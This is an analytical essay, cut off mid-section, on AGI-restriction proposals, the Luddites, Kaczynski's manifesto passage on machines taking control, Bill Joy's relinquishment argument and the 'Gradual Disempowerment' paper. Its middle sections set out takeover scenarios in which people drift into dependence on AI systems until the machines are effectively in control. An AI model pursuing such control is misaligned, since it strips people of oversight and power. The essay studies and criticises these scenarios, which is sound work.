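# Anti-technology radicalism and the case for restricting AGI research

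## What restricting AGI research meant, and who was called a Luddite

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people who expect such machines fear they could cause a catastrophe, and a number of them have proposed slowing, pausing or banning the research. From the 1990s on, these proposals appeared alongside other opposition to technology, an awkward association for their supporters. Theodore Kaczynski, the mail bomber known as the Unabomber, had written a manifesto against industrial society that warned of machines taking control. Neo-Luddite writers were broadly attacking modern technology, and Bill McKibben and other opponents of human enhancement wanted their own limits on technology.

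Being associated with anti-technology radicals may have discouraged people from calling for restrictions on AGI research, especially researchers who liked technology in general but feared AI. Some of these researchers later said they had long avoided calling for a halt. They also had other reasons to avoid it, some of them good.

### Forms of restriction

AGI has no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with the cognitive tests psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions as too centred on humans to deserve the word "general". Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than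 humans at everything cognitive. Lawmakers can avoid much of this dispute by writing laws that limit something inspectors can count, without mentioning AGI.

The mildest restriction is for a government to stop funding a line of research, which slows the work without forbidding it. Licences and safety rules go further, and a national moratorium further still. Researchers can also agree among themselves to hold off. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who argued in 2000 for stopping, used the word "relinquishment" for giving up the pursuit of certain knowledge. Other measures restrict hardware. In June 2026 New York moved closer to a legal pause on new data centres, according to NPR's *Get with the times* (2026). A person can support such a pause for reasons unrelated to AGI, but it would still affect the hardware that AGI research uses.

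*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, the most restrictive proposal in the range. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for many years. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would require approval and monitoring, and training below that would be unrestricted. The upper limit is lower than the roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already in use. Owners of more than 16 top-end chips (around $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft also bans some research on algorithms,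 since better algorithms would let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and police everyone else, with sanctions if necessary. People could keep using the AI they already had. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan gives up real benefits, creates some openings for authoritarian rule and lacks political support, but they think racing ahead is worse.

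Even this treaty would last only until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 likewise calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) takes the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms as perhaps the closest precedent. START ran for 15 years with a possible five-year extension, and a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

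All these versions of restriction are selective opposition to one technology because of its risks, whereas Kaczynski wanted wholesale opposition to industrial technology. Scher and colleagues stress that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. The two positions are easy enough to tell apart in writing, but perhaps less so in a televised argument.

### The Luddites and their name

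The original Luddites were skilled English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. The raids began in Nottinghamshire, where workers broke wide knitting frames that made cheap, inferior goods, and spread to the cloth finishers of Yorkshire and the weavers of Lancashire. Many of these men operated machines for a living. They objected to employers who used new ones to cut wages, lower quality and replace trained workers with untrained ones. They signed their letters as Ned Ludd, an apprentice who supposedly smashed his master's frame with a hammer but probably never existed. They moved from appeals to threats and then to breaking machines, and in Yorkshire four Luddites ambushed and killed a mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, the government sent about 12,000 troops, and the courts hanged or transported enough men to end the movement.

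Workers first used the name "Luddite" with pride. Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, told NPR that the authorities took it over from them. In the same piece, the journalist Brian Merchant blames its later use as an insult on prosecutors, who portrayed the men as misguided vandals, and then on generations of businessmen who found the word useful. The Luddites' defeat also hurt the name's reputation. By 1956 a spokesman for Labour, the workers' own party, was assuring Parliament that organised workers were by no means wedded to a "Luddite philosophy". In 2026 David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, still used the word as an insult when he dismissed the fear that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea".

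Some recent commentaries defend the Luddites. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (October 2025) argues that they feared what machines would do to people and who would control the terms, not the machines themselves. Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* (2026) describes today's "AI Luddites" as "not so much anti-tech as pro-human", and argues that they should demand ownership and control of AI rather than refuse to use it. This account of the original Luddites seems broadly right, although the Brookings piece mentions the death sentences and omits the killing of Horsfall.

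The Luddites' defenders argue that the problem was never the machines, only who owned them and how the owners used them. This argument gives advocates of AGI restriction less help than they might hope. Someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence thinks the machine itself is the problem, at least until somebody learns to build it safely, and would be no happier if a workers' cooperative owned it.

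### Transhumanists who feared AI

Many of the people who first worried in print about superintelligence were transhumanists. They could hardly be called Luddites, since they want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes a hoped-for future in which "posthuman" beings no longer suffer from disease, ageing and inevitable death.

In the 1990s, transhumanists met on the email list of the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. They argued there about life extension, molecular machines and minds running on computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A history of transhumanist thought*, recalls Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars, and admits that the quality of postings varied, "putting it mildly". In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist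 Association. In 2005 Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which became one of the main academic centers for research on AI risk.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes the institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, as a European study of the ethics of human enhancement. AI was one of several topics at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, spoke. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. The institute's research shifted towards AI too. Sandberg and Bostrom are insiders writing about their friends, and neither gives a head count. One of the Extropy Institute's two founders goes further in a comment at Roots of Progress, where he claims that organisations to which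 Silicon Valley later gave millions "grew out of our movement". He has an interest in saying so, but the overlap of people is real.

Anyone who believed that technology would soon transform the human condition had to ask what else it might do. Bostrom's history makes this point about molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical building of objects atom by atom. In mature form, it could help abolish most disease and ageing, but it could also be used to build vast arsenals quickly. People thought about superintelligence in the same way. They pinned their hopes on the same machine they feared, so giving it up also meant giving up the long life and abundance it might bring.

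*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) counts a failure to develop technological civilisation as an existential disaster, called "technological arrest", which made a permanent halt look like a catastrophe in itself. Bostrom also doubted that bans would hold. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach could be fatal with something like a self-replicating weapon.

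He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, governments should push research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons as long as they can, so that defences are ready before an attack. This would change the order in which technologies are developed without requiring progress as a whole to stop.

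Bostrom's idea of differential technological development allows for restriction. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, develop a similar approach modelled on low-emission energy, and say it may be beneficial to delay or halt technologies that increase risk. A working paper along the same lines, *Differential technology development*, has nearly the same name as Bostrom's idea. The hard part is deciding which technologies to speed up and which to hold back. In 2002 Bostrom wanted to speed up superintelligence, because it would help with the other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers sooner or later anyway. Scher and colleagues, writing in 2025, would firmly place it among the technologies to hold back.

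Transhumanists also used the word Luddite for their opponents. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, James Hughes (2002) writes of a "growing Luddite movement". He complained that libertarian transhumanists could not answer that movement's worries about fairness and safety. A transhumanist who came to support halting AI would be asking for something that fellow transhumanists associated with their opponents.

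### How the association could do harm

Association cost is what an argument, or the person making it, loses because people link it with someone discredited. It can arise in at least three ways, which leave very different kinds of evidence.

Some readers may reject the case for pausing AGI outright because it reminds them of the Unabomber. An experiment could test this fairly directly by giving the same argument to randomly chosen groups, telling only one group that a notorious extremist also makes it, and comparing how many people in each group agree. Polls taken before and after an attack are weaker evidence, because other news moves opinion in the same weeks.

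Opponents may also use the label deliberately. This is the easiest to document, because people who call someone a Luddite want others to hear it. Friedberg's remark is on record, though his target was a forecast about jobs, not a proposal to stop AGI. Showing that such an insult worked would require further evidence that it changed listeners' minds or led advocates to drop or soften a proposal.

Sympathisers may also keep silent because they fear the association. A researcher in 2005 might have privately thought that AGI research should stop, imagined the reaction, and written about something else. Nobody would have rejected or attacked his argument, because he never made it. The best evidence would be a letter, a draft or the minutes of a meeting from the time in which someone gave fear of association as the reason. It would also help to find that people supported restriction more readily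 in anonymous surveys than under their own names. A recollection written 15 years later would be useful, but people tend to remember their motives as better than they were, and "I was afraid of how it would look" may be more comfortable to write than "I wanted the technology" or "it never occurred to me".

People who soften their criticism to avoid the label are easier to find than people who say nothing. Kansan Uutiset's *Kone, valta ja vastarinta*, a Finnish newspaper essay on Luddism in the 2020s, opens with the phrase "I'm not a Luddite, but…" and calls it probably the safest way to begin criticising AI, since nobody can then use the word against you. The Labour spokesman of 1956 was doing much the same. Such a disclaimer is decent evidence that the speaker expected to be called a Luddite, but poor evidence that the label silences anyone, because the people who use the phrase are still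 voicing their criticism.

Another reason silence is the hardest of these to prove is that it has so many other possible causes. The imaginary researcher might think, as Bostrom did, that a ban would be evaded, or he might want superintelligence to arrive. He might also worry about his reputation for reasons unrelated to Kaczynski. Sandberg recalls that in the lean early years at Oxford, the institute's members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, and sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The World Transhumanist Association, on Bostrom's account, was founded partly to shake off an air of "cultishness". These people did care how they looked, but the embarrassment they recorded was about seeming like cranks who believed too much in technology, and calling for a halt to AI would hardly have made that worse.

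## Kaczynski's argument about machine control

Theodore Kaczynski was a mathematics prodigy who taught at Berkeley, left academia in 1969 and moved to a cabin in the Montana woods. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23, according to Fleming's *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), an archival study of his politics. Universities and airlines were among his first targets, which is why the FBI codenamed the case UNABOM and newspapers called him the "Unabomber". He also sent bombs to computer stores, and one of his bombs gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter.

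In June 1995 Kaczynski demanded that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* print his manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", and threatened to kill more people if they refused. It was 56 typewritten pages long, about 35,000 words. According to the philosopher Ole Martin Moen in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), the FBI advised the papers to print it, hoping this would help identify the writer. They published on 19 September. Barnett writes in *20 Years Later* that both papers ran only 3,000-word excerpts, but according to UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021), the *Post* printed the whole text, which agrees better with Fleming's account. Kaczynski's family recognised the style, and his brother helped the FBI find him. He was serving eight life sentences when he died in a federal prison in June 2023, apparently by suicide.

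Fleming finds little evidence that Kaczynski was delusional, though many people would like to dismiss the manifesto as the work of a madman. Kaczynski did seek help for depression, anxiety and insomnia, and his own lawyers argued, over his vehement objections, that he was seriously mentally ill. A psychiatrist for the defence provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia. The prosecutors thought he was sane and said his ideology was a cover for vengeance and hatred. Fleming rejects that account too. In his journals, Kaczynski wrote of wanting revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for what it was doing to freedom, which is a political motive as well as a personal one. His crimes don't make his argument invalid, so it has to be judged by whether each step holds.

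### The passage on intelligent machines

Most of Kaczynski's manifesto concerns psychology and freedom. He discusses machines in paragraphs 172 to 174, in the original numbering kept by a University of Washington course on ethics and technology. Just before that, in paragraph 171, he supposes that industrial society survives the next several decades and eventually runs smoothly, and asks what kind of society it would be.

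He then supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can. Vast organised systems of machines would presumably do all the work, he says, with no need for human effort. People would either let the machines make all their own decisions without oversight or keep control of them.

If the machines decide for themselves, nobody can guess what they will do, and the human race is at their mercy. Kaczynski expects readers to object that people would never be so foolish as to hand over power. He replies that they need not hand it over, and the machines need not seize it. People could drift into the position by a series of steps:

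1. Society grows more complex, and machines grow more intelligent.
2. People leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. The machines are now in effective control, and people depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

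If people keep control of the machines, Kaczynski thinks the average person might still run a car or a home computer, but a tiny elite would run the large systems. Better techniques would give this elite more control over everyone else, and it would no longer need them because machines would do the work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the majority. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the majority died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would keep everybody fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, and would "treat" anyone who became dissatisfied. Kaczynski thinks people living this way might be happy, but no freer than domestic animals.

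### Objections to the steps

The opening postulate assumes machines more capable than AGI requires, and it doesn't show that people would have nothing to do. If machines were better at every job but still scarce or expensive, employers would have reason to hire people for the jobs where the machines' advantage was smallest, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Some customers would also pay extra for a human nurse or teacher. The wages might not cover food and rent, but the end of human work depends on what machines can do and also on costs and tastes, which Kaczynski doesn't discuss.

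Kaczynski considers two cases, one in which machines make all their own decisions and one in which they don't. The second case includes many possible societies, but he describes only the one in which a tiny elite controls the machines. An elected government might run them instead, thousands of owners might keep one another in check, or people might leave some fields to machines and keep control of others. Kaczynski moves from human control to elite control by remarking that things will be "just as it is today". Anyone who thinks voters and customers have some influence today can reasonably reject that step.

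Rule by an elite might also be only a stage on the way to rule by machines. The drift into dependence has to begin while people still control their machines, and the elite could drift like everybody else.

Kaczynski did not claim to have covered everything, and he introduces the cases as "several possibilities". In paragraph 175 he considers what happens if AI research fails, and in 176 he allows for mixtures, such as a world where machines do the important work and people shine one another's shoes. Ray Kurzweil reprinted an excerpt that stops at 174, and Joy later reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), so readers of these reprints saw the two cases without the additions.

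The drift argument is the strongest part of the passage because it doesn't depend on malicious machines or foolish people. Kaczynski prepares for it in paragraph 127 with the history of the car. At first cars only added to people's freedom, since anyone who preferred to walk could still do so. Then cities spread out to suit drivers, and many people could no longer get to work without a car or a bus. Nobody had voted for that outcome, but each decision along the way had seemed sensible. He expects roughly the same thing to happen with machines that give good advice.

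Even so, the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A patient who could never perform an operation can still choose her surgeon, refuse the operation or sue afterwards, largely because other surgeons can judge the work. Whether people could hold machines to account in the same way depends on whether anyone could still check their decisions, perhaps with the help of other machines. Kaczynski assumes that nobody could check them.

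Dependence alone doesn't amount to control either. Many people would die if a large city switched off its electricity for a month, but the power grid doesn't govern the city. Machines would be in charge only if people couldn't do without them and had also left them real discretion. Even then, Kaczynski would have shown only that switching everything off at once would be a disaster. People might still replace one system with another, or give the machines up over decades while relearning lost skills. That would be expensive, and rivals who kept their machines would get ahead. Such competition would help his argument a good deal, but he doesn't mention it in these paragraphs.

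In the elite case, Kaczynski is right that rulers who need no workers have lost one reason to look after people. But he gives no argument that they would want people dead. He only lists what elites of different temperaments might do. The gentlest outcome, in which the elite act as shepherds to everyone else, is a disaster only if one accepts his theory that people need what he called the power process. This means having goals that take effort and reaching a reasonable number of them, and he thought hobbies were a poor substitute. Without that theory, the shepherds' subjects would still have lost all political power, which is bad enough, but it isn't obvious that they would be worse off than most people who have ever lived.

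Kaczynski also does not estimate how likely such machines are or when they might arrive. The whole passage is conditional and contains no recommendation.

### From the machines to the revolution

Someone could accept all three paragraphs and conclude that the law should spread ownership of the machines widely, keep human judges in the courts, or stop AGI research. Kaczynski concluded that revolutionaries should destroy industrial society. That conclusion requires other premises. He gives the most important one in paragraph 121, where he argues that modern technology is a unified system whose parts depend on one another, so nobody can discard the "bad" parts and keep the "good" ones. His example is medicine, which relies on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment.

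Kaczynski's example shows that medicine needs many other industries, but not that it needs all of them. Doctors in 1995 treated patients effectively without machines more intelligent than they were. The case for selective restriction depends on useful technologies like medicine being able to continue without the restricted ones.

Supporters of restriction can't claim that the separation is clean, however, because the chips and algorithms that Scher and colleagues' treaty would control also have many harmless uses. Kaczynski was right that technologies are interconnected, but his argument requires that they be impossible to separate without unacceptable losses, and he doesn't show that.

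In paragraph 124, Kaczynski makes a different objection, about temptation. He predicts that no code of ethics could confine genetic engineering to a minor role for long, because so many of its uses, such as curing disease, would seem plainly good. This would be a problem even if good and bad technologies were easy to tell apart. The objection is fairly respectable, and Bostrom had much the same doubt about bans, but he proposed differential technological development in response. Kaczynski wrote in paragraph 129 that technology would keep forcing freedom back, "short of the overthrow of the whole technological system".

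Even if Kaczynski were right about both the tangle and the temptation, revolution would not be justified unless the collapse of industrial society were better than its survival. Moen argues that Kaczynski's case rests mainly on the ethical assumption that any bombed-out world, after any amount of suffering, is better than any future technological civilisation. Very few people who fear AGI believe this. Most fear it because it might kill a lot of people, but the collapse of industry would do that too, for the reason Kaczynski gives when he says that people who depend on machines cannot simply turn them off. He acknowledged in the manifesto that the world's population would necessarily fall once the industrial system was gone, and he wrote in 2009 that he would prefer a world with a thousandth as many people.

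Proof that AGI was safe wouldn't have won Kaczynski over either. He conceded that a rational plan might one day solve environmental problems, but Fleming points out that Kaczynski would still have wanted to destroy the system, because rational management was the opposite of the wildness he valued. Scher and colleagues could accept a safe superintelligence, but Kaczynski would have seen one that looked after a contented population as the world of the good shepherds and another reason for revolution.

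### Ellul and the other sources

Early commentators mostly had to guess what Kaczynski had read. Fleming read copies of the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from the cabin, along with decades of prison letters. He found that Kaczynski took his critique of technology mainly from Jacques Ellul, a left-wing French sociologist who wrote about technology, propaganda and revolution. Kaczynski's ideas about the power process, and the "surrogate activities" that modern people use to replace it, came from the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman.

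UnHerd quotes an earlier study in which Fleming summarizes the manifesto in five claims. Modern technology is an indivisible, self-perpetuating system outside human control. People are biologically and psychologically unsuited to living in it. If it keeps developing, it will inevitably destroy or completely subordinate humanity. Nobody can reform the system, so only a revolution can avert the catastrophe. Left-wing activism is a pseudo-rebellion that distracts people from the problem.

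The machine passage seems to illustrate the third claim in this list. Kaczynski thought that people had already lost control of the technological system and that intelligent computers would only complete the process. His idea of a system that nobody steers probably comes mostly from Ellul, but the details of the passage, such as the ruthless, humane and soft-hearted elites, may well be Kaczynski's own.

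Ellul had nothing to do with violence. He and Kaczynski corresponded, according to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023), but Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. Someone who sounds like Kaczynski on technology may simply have read some of the same books.

In 1995 Tony Snow, a television host who had written speeches for the first President Bush, said the most striking thing about Kaczynski's manifesto was how much it sounded like *Earth in the Balance*, by Vice President Al Gore. Fleming treats this as retaliation. After the left blamed Republicans and the gun lobby for the Oklahoma City bombing that April, conservatives blamed environmentalists for the Unabomber. The charge was largely false. Apart from the ideal of "wild nature", Fleming traces none of Kaczynski's concepts to environmentalist writers, and Kaczynski hadn't heard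 of the radical group Earth First! until about 1987, nearly a decade after he began sending bombs.

This is good evidence that opponents were ready to use Kaczynski against people who shared a little of his vocabulary. It isn't evidence that Gore or the environmentalists lost any support, and none of it concerned AI.

Kaczynski also sought links with radical environmentalists. In an essay of strategic advice for Earth First!, he urged its members to devote at least half their journal to topics such as genetic engineering, computer technology and propaganda. In a 2016 book he told followers to keep their own movement separate from radical environmentalism, and to work with such groups only to win advantages for the anti-technology cause, or even to take one over. Some later admirers turned to violence, including a Mexican group that began sending bombs to scientists in 2011. A moderate critic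 of technology therefore had practical reasons to keep a distance, in addition to concerns about public image.

### Gradual disempowerment

Thirty years after the manifesto, a group of academics and AI researchers published a paper raising a worry very close to paragraph 173. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system plotting to take it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because all these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order.

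AI could remove that need. Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, and Kulveit and colleagues consider a future in which it falls towards zero. Firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. Trouble in one system would also spread to the others. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for weaker rules. If the government supported displaced workers, they would come to depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

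As in Kaczynski's version, each decision to delegate seems reasonable to the person making it, and people end up with an economy and laws too complex for them to understand. Kaczynski wrote of domestic animals, and Kulveit and colleagues similarly compare people to "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

The newer argument is better in at least two ways. It includes competition, which explains why people might be unable to gradually give up machines they had come to regret. It also gives a reason to think that rulers who no longer needed their subjects would neglect them. States funded by oil revenue rather than taxes already tend to be less attentive to their citizens, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might be too. Kulveit and colleagues are also more careful about how bad things would get. In their milder scenario, people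 remain wealthy but lose their say over where the economy is going. People struggle to obtain food and shelter only in the extreme scenario.

Kulveit and colleagues differ most from Kaczynski in their view of earlier technology. Kaczynski opened his manifesto by calling the Industrial Revolution a disaster for the human race. Kulveit and colleagues think earlier technologies either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, so people were still needed. They think AI is different because it might replace human thought in every area. If they are right, it makes sense to limit AI specifically, and there is no reason to attack medicine or electricity as well.

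Their proposals are therefore ordinary: mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, taxes on AI revenue, stronger democratic institutions and international coordination. They write that limits on AI would probably be stopgaps, since firms and countries would profit by evading them, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They are almost as pessimistic about reform as Kaczynski was, but they want to keep looking for a plan. They even count the threat of revolt among the protections people might lose, because a state with advanced AI could detect and suppress unrest before it grew.

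Both arguments also assume that the technology keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' paper and others like it assume uninterrupted progress. Kaczynski openly makes much the same assumption when he supposes that industrial society survives and the computer scientists succeed. People who want to halt AGI research can accept either argument as a warning, because they aim to prevent that progress.

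None of this shows that Kaczynski influenced the later paper. Kulveit and colleagues cite neither him nor Ellul, Joy or Kurzweil. The predecessors they name include Bostrom, who in 2002 listed the slow erosion of human values among the existential risks, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, because authors sometimes leave out an embarrassing predecessor. But there is no sign that this happened here, and anyone who thinks for long about handing decisions to machines could arrive at the same worry independently.

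## Bill Joy's use of the passage, and the replies of Kurzweil and More

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with their machines and live almost indefinitely, reprinted Kaczynski's passage on intelligent machines in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". Many people first read the passage there and didn't learn who wrote it until they turned the page. One was Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language.

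Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether robots could be conscious, and he gave Joy part of the unpublished book. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear someone he respected call them a near-term possibility. When he read the excerpt, the passage by Kaczynski troubled him most.

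Joy began handing the book to friends and watching how they reacted when they read the passage and then discovered who wrote it. This was a rough version of the experiment that would measure association cost, but Joy had no comparison group and didn't report the reactions. The one answer he did report, from the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, was about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, rather than the passage. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

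Joy's cover story in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* quotes the passage at length and only then names Kaczynski, whose actions Joy calls murderous and criminally insane. One of the victims, David Gelernter, was Joy's friend, and Joy had felt that he could easily be the next target. Joy wrote that Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, but that saying so did not dismiss his argument, and he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

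Joy was careful to limit this to a single passage. After several paragraphs about his career, he wrote that he trusted it was clear he was not a Luddite. He added that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life, which is roughly the opposite of Kaczynski's opening claim. He also defended Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had criticised genetically modified crops, against a *New York Times* headline that promised rice with built-in vitamin A "unless the Luddites win". Gregg Easterbrook, who wrote the article, then wrote in *Rants & Raves* (2000), Wired's letters column, that the newspaper had chosen the word and that he didn't think such critics were Luddites.

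All this care suggests that Joy expected the association with Kaczynski to hurt him. If he had cared mainly about his image, he could have left Kaczynski out and quoted only Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher whose book contained similar material. Moravec compared people facing superior robots to the marsupials of South America, almost all of which died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He thought robot industries might likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, unless governments taxed the robots' output to support them.

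### The case for relinquishment

Joy's case for relinquishment hardly depends on Kaczynski's passage. Joy saw the drift into dependence on machines as an example of unintended consequences, like the resistant bacteria bred by overusing antibiotics. His own argument begins with self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered germ, a molecular machine or an intelligent robot might copy itself, and the copies might do the same. He called the fields that could produce such things "GNR", for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

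Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to build the new technologies. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that extreme individuals would gain a power that only states had held before. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," he wrote. Joy therefore treats Kaczynski both as someone who warned about technology and as the kind of person who would become more dangerous with it.

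Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. The first was leaving Earth, but he thought most people would have to stay behind and the dangers would probably follow those who left. The second was building defences. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system could malfunction and attack the biosphere. He thought that defences against any of these technologies would come too late, and that developing the defences would be at least as dangerous as the threats. He therefore saw relinquishment as the only realistic option.

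Joy argues by elimination, and he rejects defence rather quickly, mostly by analogy with missile shields and autoimmune disease. Vaccines are a defence too, and they have done far less harm than the diseases they prevent. If defences can work for some of these technologies, governments could follow Bostrom's principle of differential technological development and build the defences first.

Joy cited the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons as a precedent. It had done so unilaterally and without preconditions, because it saw that the weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The US decision is a good precedent in that a government stopped a line of work partly to keep others from benefiting from it. But the Soviet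 Union signed the 1972 convention and went on to run a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Joy does not mention. Biological weapons also had little commercial value, so giving them up meant little economic loss.

Joy admitted that his own proposal would be harder to enforce. A ban is harder to verify when the forbidden work looks like legitimate work, and companies were pursuing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit. He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would get new protections for their intellectual property so that they could be open without putting it at risk. Scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. But the 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspectors, so the system Joy wanted to enlarge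 barely existed.

Joy never listed what people should relinquish. He wrote of "certain" technologies within the three fields, and thought the vitamin-enriched rice was probably a good thing if its developers took care. He didn't call for an end to all AI research or leave his own job, though he could imagine a day when he would be morally obliged to stop his work. Most of his critics assumed he wanted to shut down whole fields. His essay can be read that way, but he didn't clearly call for it.

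AI doesn't fit the argument well. Joy thought computing power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that it would then be "only a small step" to a robot species. But he didn't show that a small group could build one with knowledge alone. If the work takes enormous numbers of chips, as Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, then lone fanatics can't do it, and inspectors can count the chips. AI would then be easier to restrict than engineered germs, which fit Joy's argument best.

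### The reception in 2000

Joy's essay began circulating in mid-March. On 15 March Cisler (2000), in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, recommended it to an email list about internet culture because of Joy's credentials, and mentioned that he "comments quite a bit on Ted Kaczynski". Two days later The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called it a landmark essay and complained that "sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals," had seized on the Kaczynski quotation.

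The Register's report is early but weak evidence that Joy's choice of quotation gave his opponents something to use against him. The Register named nobody and gave no example, and the remark about Sun's rivals looks like a guess.

Television and the newspapers mostly treated Joy as a distinguished scientist with a warning. *Good Morning America* introduced him by comparing the essay to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Virginia Postrel wrote in *Joy, to the World*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, that the comparison had come from Joy himself in an interview with *The Washington Post*.

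The letters Wired printed in July were largely favourable. Scott McNealy, who ran Sun, wrote that perhaps everyone should spend more time on the issues his colleague had raised. The Los Angeles chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility gave Joy an award. Few of the letters mentioned Kaczynski. One reader quoted his line about handing power to the machines and replied that people had already surrendered their air, land and water to the car. George Dyson, a historian of computing, contrasted "the Kurzweils" with "the Kaczynskis", as if they were two schools of forecasters.

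The letters are a poor guide to public opinion, because *Wired* chose them and had good reason to promote its own cover story. But the magazine printed plenty of criticism, mostly arguing that relinquishment was impractical or tyrannical, or that the machines were a long way off. Richard Wallace, who built chatbots, complained instead that most people in AI were barely making a living, and that the last thing they needed was regulation or publicity that worried their investors.

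Transhumanists were less friendly to Joy. A post of 14 June on the Extropians' email list, *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), counted 85 responses from readers. The writer had expected them to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here", and was disappointed that many agreed with "Joy's (and the Unabomber's) forebodings". The writer clearly linked Joy with Kaczynski, though only in a parenthesis, but the stated worry was that every group that wanted to coerce others would now call for "relinquishment".

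The quotation also confused at least one reader. In *Bill Joy's Fears*, Kilty (2000) told visitors to his website that Joy called his own concerns "New Luddite" thinking. The phrase came from the heading above the passage in Kurzweil's book, and Joy had expressly rejected the label. Kilty's mistake is a small but real example of harm by association. Even so, he answered the argument premise by premise, a fuller response than many controversial essays get.

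### Whether relinquishment could work

Kurzweil was an unusual opponent because he accepted most of Joy's fears and had helped to cause them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the technologies were impossible. He attributes his disagreement with Joy to the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how much people should give up at once.

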